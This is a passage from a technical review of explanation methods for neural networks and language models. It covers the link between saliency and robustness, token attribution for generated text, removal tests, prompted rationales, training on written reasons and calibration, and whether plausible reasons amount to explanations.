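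The relationship was much weaker for single images. Within one ImageNet network, the robustness of the prediction for an image had no visible correlation with the alignment between the image and its map, although the correlation was strong on MNIST. The linear case may explain why. If the classifier adds a constant b to x · z, robustness becomes |x · z + b| / ‖z‖, while alignment stays the same. With x = (3, 4), z = (1, 0) and b = −2, alignment is still 3 but robustness is only 1. A deep network behaves as if it had a different z and b around each image, so a clear map might indicate that a network is more robust on average, but not which of its predictions are robust.

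These results show that a correlation between human-looking maps and robust models could arise even if training the maps to look human did nothing for robustness. Etmann and colleagues suggest a penalty that would increase alignment directly,

λ (‖x‖² ‖g‖² − (x · g)²)

where g is the gradient. It is zero when the map is proportional to the image. But they warn that the first part also penalises large gradients, which makes networks more robust by itself. An experiment with this penalty would therefore need a control for the size of the gradients. Alignment losses based on human highlights have the same difficulty, as Shrestha and colleagues' results with random regions showed.

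The reverse explanation also has limits. Resisting tiny deliberate changes to the input is different from coping with a new hospital or a new source of reviews, and training a network to resist them usually lowers its ordinary accuracy. The reverse explanation also cannot account for all of the gains in *VisFIS*. When *VisFIS* changed only the regions used in the alignment objective, accuracy on shifted data fell by about four points. To separate the two directions, researchers could train some networks for robustness without any highlights and measure whether their maps come to match human ones. They could train others to match human highlights while keeping the size of their gradients fixed, and measure whether robustness improves.

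## Highlights and stated reasons in generative language models

A sentiment classifier has one output to explain, but a language model makes a separate prediction for every token, using the prompt and the text it has already written. A saliency map for generated text therefore has to specify which part of the response it explains. People can also ask the model which words mattered or why it gave an answer. These self-explanations often look sensible, but they need to be tested for faithfulness as much as saliency maps do.

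### Explaining one token or a whole response

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, the 2026 paper whose test prompts combined evidence with a distracting passage, explains one generated token at a time. Its score for token i of the prompt is

sᵢ = Mᵢ × (½Sᵢ + ½Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is token i's share of the information that attention carries to the position where the model makes its prediction. Sᵢ measures curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the explained token's log-probability changes as token i's embedding changes. It is meant to detect influence that a plain gradient misses when the slope is close to zero. Iᵢ is how far the model's next-token probabilities shift when token i is masked.

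When a model is asked "In which part of the plant does photosynthesis mainly take place?", a saliency map for the first token of its answer works well if the answer begins with "leaves", but if it begins with "In the leaves", the map mostly explains a choice of phrasing.

The simplest way to explain a longer response is to compute a map for each of its tokens and add up each prompt word's scores. Walker and Ewetz (*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, 2025) point out that this ignores influence that passes through text the model has already written. Suppose a prompt gives a ticket price of £4, an order of three tickets and a booking fee of £2, and the model writes "The tickets cost £12, so the total is £14." Suppose also that 80% of the influence on "£14" comes from "£12" and 20% from the fee, while "£12" depends equally on the price and the number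 of tickets.

| Part of the prompt | Direct influence on "£14" | Including influence through "£12" |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket price | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Number of tickets | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Booking fee | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Walker and Ewetz put all the direct influences into a table A and add up every indirect route:

total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The sum is finite because later tokens cannot influence earlier ones. To keep the totals stable, Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and scale the influences on each token so that they add up to one. The method therefore ignores any effect a prompt word has in making the response less likely. They describe the result as an abstraction, not a picture of the model's internal computation. They report average gains of up to 40% over adding up direct scores, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters.

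*Tracing the Evidence* introduces VTRACE, which similarly follows indirect routes in models that read both images and text. In one example, the relevant part of the image was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following only the strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding up all routes raised it to 2nd.

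### Holding the response fixed

A removal test for a classifier tracks the probability of one label. When someone removes part of a prompt, a generative model may write a different passage, and there is no single label to track. The usual solution is to keep the original response and calculate how probable the model finds it under the altered prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* uses the average

f(x) = exp((1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

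where x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response. Averaging stops long responses from scoring low merely because they multiply more probabilities together. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, f is 0.71. If an altered prompt lowers the last probability to 0.05, f falls to 0.33.

The average can also hide a large change in the important word's probability. In a response of 100 tokens, the same tenfold fall in one token's probability lowers f by only about 2%. Fixing the response causes another problem, because the model still receives the earlier part of the response as input. If someone removes the ticket price from the prompt, the model can still read "The tickets cost £12" in the response, and "£14" may remain very likely. The test then detects the price's influence only on "£12".

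VTRACE ranks the input tokens and alters them in up to 20 groups, blurring parts of the image and replacing question words with a padding token. It uses this kind of test because nobody has labels showing which tokens a model used to produce its reasoning. As in removal tests for classifiers, the changes also make the input unfamiliar. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at a picture. FlashTrace follows influence through a limited number of generated steps, and ReAgent replaces tokens with likely alternatives.

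| Method | Image and text, insertion (higher is better) | Image and text, deletion (lower is better) | Image only, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 0.371 | 0.325 | 0.505 |
| HETA | 0.489 | 0.245 | 0.497 |
| Attention rollout | 0.501 | 0.273 | 0.539 |
| FlashTrace | 0.554 | 0.204 | 0.555 |
| VTRACE | 0.581 | 0.180 | 0.600 |

VTRACE came first on all six benchmarks. Most of its advantage came from following indirect routes. Without them, its average insertion score for images and text together fell from 0.610 to 0.470. Its scores were about as good when the model's answer was wrong (0.640) as when it was right (0.626), so a high score does not indicate that the answer is correct.

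The same researchers used VTRACE in training, giving extra weight to the 40% of response tokens with the highest scores. A smaller model trained this way averaged 65.27 over eight benchmarks, compared with 63.99 when all tokens were weighted equally. The comparison does not show whether extra weight on randomly chosen tokens would have helped too.

### Methods tested by their creators

HETA scored much better in its own paper. On a test called LongRA, which inserts distracting sentences between related words, it scored 10.3 with GPT-J, while the next best method scored 2.05 and attention rollout scored 0.41. The scores come from a version of Zhao and Aletras' test, which partly blanks out words according to their importance. HETA's 25-fold lead over attention rollout did not carry over to the image-only insertion tests in *Tracing the Evidence*, where attention rollout beat HETA on all six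 benchmarks and HETA came last or second to last of eight methods. The comparison is not quite fair to HETA, which was designed to explain single tokens in text models.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* defines another score as the attribution on the evidence minus the attribution on the distracting passage, after scaling the total to one. This score cannot exceed 1, yet the paper reports values of up to 5.10, so the published numbers must come from a different calculation. The paper also describes the labels behind its alignment results as human annotations, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced them.

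Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, derive a score from the model's own probabilities. It compares the probability of the fixed response with its average probability over all words that could have stood in the same place:

score = log [p(response | prompt) / Σ_w p(w | rest of the prompt) × p(response | prompt with w)]

Suppose two words fit equally well, and the response has a probability of 0.08 with the original word and 0.02 with the other. The average is 0.05, so the score is log(0.08/0.05), or 0.47. A negative score means other words would have made the response more likely. If the rest of the prompt leaves no doubt about the missing word, the score is zero even if the model depends on that word.

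Such a score can lead to a direct check. In one example, a small Llama model gave a rambling answer to a question about the launch of the Cassini space probe. Part of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative score, and the model ranked a token from "Sentence" higher. When Shilpika and colleagues replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer. They also compared their method with five others on four scores, including infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and found that it was usually better or close behind. They used only seven prompts, too few to rank the methods reliably.

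Most researchers who propose a method for generated text judge it by removal tests, and their methods often include a removal step. HETA masks each token, VTRACE masks the image and the text to decide how much credit to give each, and the probabilistic score averages over a word to remove its effect. As Zhou and Shah warned for classifiers, a method may do well on a test because its calculation resembles the test. Independent comparisons on prompts with known answers would be more informative.

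### When the model already knows the content

A language model can write the same sentence after someone removes its source from the prompt, because the model also learned the content in training. Suppose a prompt contains ten facts about Marie Curie, including her birthplace, and the model writes that she was born in Warsaw. It will probably write the same thing without that fact, so the removal test gives the fact a low score, although the model may have copied it from the prompt the first time. As with a review that contains both "wonderful" and "superb", either source is enough, but here one of them is in the model's weights, which don't change when text is removed from the prompt.

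Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, with a method that needs only a model's text. They trained a small network to recognise which prompt and response sentences belong together, and used it to train a second network that selects the prompt sentences behind a chosen response sentence. In their main test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were told to write short biographies using only the facts in a list. Each model then wrote a new biography, either from only the selected facts or from all the others.

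Another model estimated whether the new text implied or contradicted the chosen sentence. Higher scores are better when only the selected facts remain, and lower scores when those facts are removed.

| Source of the selection | Llama, only selected facts | Llama, selected facts removed | Gemma, only selected facts | Gemma, selected facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.800 | 0.572 |
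| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.839 | 0.589 |
| The model that wrote the text | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.714 | 0.425 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.625 | 0.505 | 0.805 | 0.565 |
| Random selection | 0.408 | 0.652 | 0.531 | 0.814 |

Rezaee and colleagues attribute the scores that remain after removal to memory, but did not test this. The 0.51 is also hard to interpret because the score leaves out the probability that the new text neither implies nor contradicts the sentence. If the judging model gives probabilities of 0.90 to "neither", 0.06 to "implies" and 0.04 to "contradicts", the score is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60. A text with no information about a person's birthplace could therefore score above 0.5.

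Their third score partly corrects for memory. It keeps the original sentence fixed and compares its log-probability L under three prompts:

share kept = (L with altered prompt − L with empty prompt) / (L with full prompt − L with empty prompt)

Suppose the sentence about Warsaw has a log-probability of −2 with all the facts and −12 with an empty prompt. Removing the birthplace might lower it only to −4, because the name Marie Curie is still there, and the share kept would be 0.8. For an unknown person, it might fall to −10, and the share would be 0.2. Subtracting the empty-prompt result does not remove the effect of facts the model has memorized about a name, because an empty prompt contains no name.

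This score was still 0.534 for Llama and 0.574 for Gemma after removing the sentences chosen by the new method, but only 0.197 and 0.247 after removing the facts that shared words with the response. Much of what survived the first removal may therefore have come from relevant facts that the method missed, not from memory. The scores also measure different things, since a fact can survive in new words even if the original wording becomes unlikely. A cleaner test would use invented people or change the facts. For example, if the prompt falsely said that Marie Curie was born in Vienna and the model wrote "Vienna", that would show it had used the prompt.

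### Asking the model which words mattered

When prompted, a language model can also name the important words itself. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared these highlights with attribution on e-SNLI and on short biographies labelled by medical occupation. For the sentence pair "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing", people marked "Five" and "ten" as the reason for the label "contradiction". GPT-4 Turbo named "children" and "ten", and Llama 3 named "children" and "playing".

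The table gives the F1 score for agreement with people's highlights, where 100 is perfect. Both kinds of highlight contained as many words as the person had marked. Each entry is the score for the better of two prompts or the best of three attribution methods. Randomly chosen words scored 27 on e-SNLI and 22 on the biographies.

| Model | e-SNLI, attribution | e-SNLI, prompted | Biographies, attribution | Biographies, prompted |
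|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 50.9 | 41.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.8 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 55.8 | – | 59.3 |

Prompted highlights agreed better with people on the biographies, but the two kinds of highlights did almost equally well on e-SNLI. The prompts in this comparison also supplied the correct label. A model given the label "contradiction" can find words that justify it even if it could not have predicted that label itself, so agreement partly measures how well the model can imitate the way people justify answers.

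To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues hid the highlighted words and counted how often the model changed its label. This checks consistency, because the model should not give the same answer without the words that decided it. Prompted highlights were generally less faithful than attributions. However, before fine-tuning, the open models were close to guessing on e-SNLI, and some gave the same label to almost every input. If a model always gives the same label, hiding words cannot change it, even if the highlights are good. After fine-tuning on each task, both prompted highlights and attributions became more faithful. An earlier study of self-explanations by Madsen and colleagues (2024), which Fayyaz and colleagues cite, also found that faithfulness depended on the model and the dataset.

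The results of the 2026 biography experiment are also mixed. Rezaee and colleagues write that their method beats the models' own explanations, but Gemma's own explanations did better on entailment. The entailment gap between keeping and removing the selected facts was 0.289 when Gemma selected them and 0.228 when the new method did. For Llama, the new method had the larger gap (0.108 versus 0.066). The models' own selections did worse on the other two measures. On similarity in meaning, for example, their gap was negative for both models, so the text generated without the selected facts was closer to the chosen sentence than the text generated from those facts alone.

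A model with special access to its own reasons should explain its own text better than other models can. Gemma did so on the entailment score, where Gemini's selections had a gap of 0.240. But Gemini (0.120) and Gemma (0.083) both explained Llama's text better than Llama did. A model may only be judging which facts a sentence would normally come from, as an outside reader would.

### Training on written reasons

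Researchers also train language models to write out reasons before they answer. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes models more accurate and more reliable on 18 tasks, from arithmetic to sentiment. For each task, GPT-3.5 wrote reasons for 20,000 training examples, and the researchers kept only the reasons that led to the right answer. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B to produce the reasons and then the answer, and another to produce only the answer.

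Reliability here means calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers sampled ten responses to each question and took the most common answer. Its share of the ten was the model's confidence. They then grouped the answers by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

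If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the calibration error for that group is 0.3. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong often, but its confidence helps people decide which answers to check.

Training on reasons raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks overall. Calibration was better than with answer-only training on 12 tasks, so on at least five tasks the model became less accurate but better calibrated. On the five tasks where calibration improved most, the average calibration error was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training on reasons. Before training, it was 0.122 without reasons and 0.105 with them, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the damage that answer-only training did to calibration.

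Changes in accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated across tasks (0.97). Zhu and colleagues attribute this to task difficulty, since harder tasks gained more on both measures. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, because if a model is almost certain of every answer, its calibration error is roughly its error rate, and any gain in accuracy improves calibration by about the same amount. The confidence measure may also favour stated reasons, because ten sampled chains of reasoning can vary more than ten sampled short answers.

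Training on written reasons differs from training with an alignment loss in two ways. First, an alignment loss penalises a model for relying on words outside a human highlight, whereas training on written reasons penalises it for producing text that differs from those reasons, and doesn't directly control which words of the question it uses. Second, a model trained on written reasons also writes reasons at test time and can use them as intermediate steps, which probably explains the large gains in arithmetic. A model trained with an alignment loss answers without extra steps. The gains from written reasons are therefore not evidence that matching human highlights would make predictions more reliable.

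### Do plausible reasons explain a decision?

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a believable reason for it, and identifying what produced it. The paper argues that the first two alone are not yet an explanation. A system could do both by predicting the choice from correlations and then adding a persuasive story. The paper is about language models that explain human choices, but the distinction also applies to models that explain their own.

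A model might predict which gamble people will choose and attribute the choice to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A general dislike of risk could lead to the same choice. To support the stated reason, researchers would need to use gambles for which the two explanations predict different choices, or present the same outcomes as gains and then as losses. They should also check whether a system that sees only the choice and makes up a reason afterwards would pass the same test.

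The strongest reply is that an explanation should need only accurate prediction and a psychologically plausible reason. People's reports of their motives can also be incomplete or invented afterwards, yet they are treated as explanations. This reply is most convincing when the reasons help predict choices in new situations, since that is part of what a theory is expected to do. But a reason that predicts what happens when its supposed cause changes has already passed the kind of test the paper calls for. If a reason merely accompanies accurate predictions, the made-up story would do just as well. As for the comparison with people, the paper argues that psychologists do not take verbal reports at face value either.

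A model's explanation of its own answer needs a similar test. If a model's stated reason for refusing a loan is late payments, removing them from the application should change its decision more than removing an unrelated detail. A faithful reason would still explain only the model's decision, and a human loan officer might have refused the same application for a different reason.
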